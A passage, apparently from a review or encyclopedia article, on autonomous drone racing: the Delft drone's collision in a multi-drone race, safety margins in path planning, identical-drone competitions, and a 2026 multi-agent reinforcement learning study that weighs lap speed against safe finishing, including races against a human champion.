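Speed became a disadvantage when four autonomous drones flew together. Delft's drone took off first, caught up with slower drones it could not detect, and flew into one of them. It placed third. Azhari and colleagues' drone came second in 37.2 seconds because only two drones in its group finished and none finished in the other group. Each of the six Delft networks had trained alone on the track, so a safer one would have been less likely to collide only because it flew slower.

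### Other teams and later races

Teams that plan a path instead of training a policy also have to choose a safety margin. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) built a racing drone whose maximum thrust was about 7 times its weight, but they planned its path as if the maximum were 3.8 times, to allow for errors in the model. They also made the path pass through the centre of every gate. The drone's best lap took 5.60 seconds, compared with 5.04 for a professional pilot who flew a replica of the same weight. The planner applied the thrust margin to the entire lap, whereas the Delft team trained with a separate range for each parameter and could narrow the ranges as the measurements improved.

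In the January 2026 Abu Dhabi race, all teams again flew identical drones and could change only the software, according to TU Wien Informatics, whose students took part. Brejlová's *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* describes a similar contest in the United States with a single camera on each drone. Training for identical drones still needs some randomisation, since even in 2025 the quality of the motion sensors varied from one drone to the next.

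The most detailed results on racing in traffic come from a laboratory. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained drones against varied opponents and gave each drone the others' positions and speeds. In 64,000 simulated four-drone races, policies that had trained alone averaged 4.93 seconds a lap but failed to finish most of their races. Policies trained against varied opponents averaged 4.96 seconds and finished more often than those from any other training method. Caution added only 0.6 per cent to their lap time, probably because each drone had its rivals' positions and needed to give way only when one was close, whereas a drone with unknown thrust has to leave a margin in every turn.

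They also raced real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. Schaepper completed all ten runs alone on the track, but only 53 per cent of the distance on average in one-against-one races, where the policy completed all of it. Geles and colleagues attribute the drop to the pilot taking more risks to catch up. Such risks may be worth taking when behind, since the policies trained alone also won more of the simulated races than any others, despite their crashes. They conclude that the fastest policies may be the better choice when only first place counts, and that the safer policies are better under any scoring that rewards finishing.
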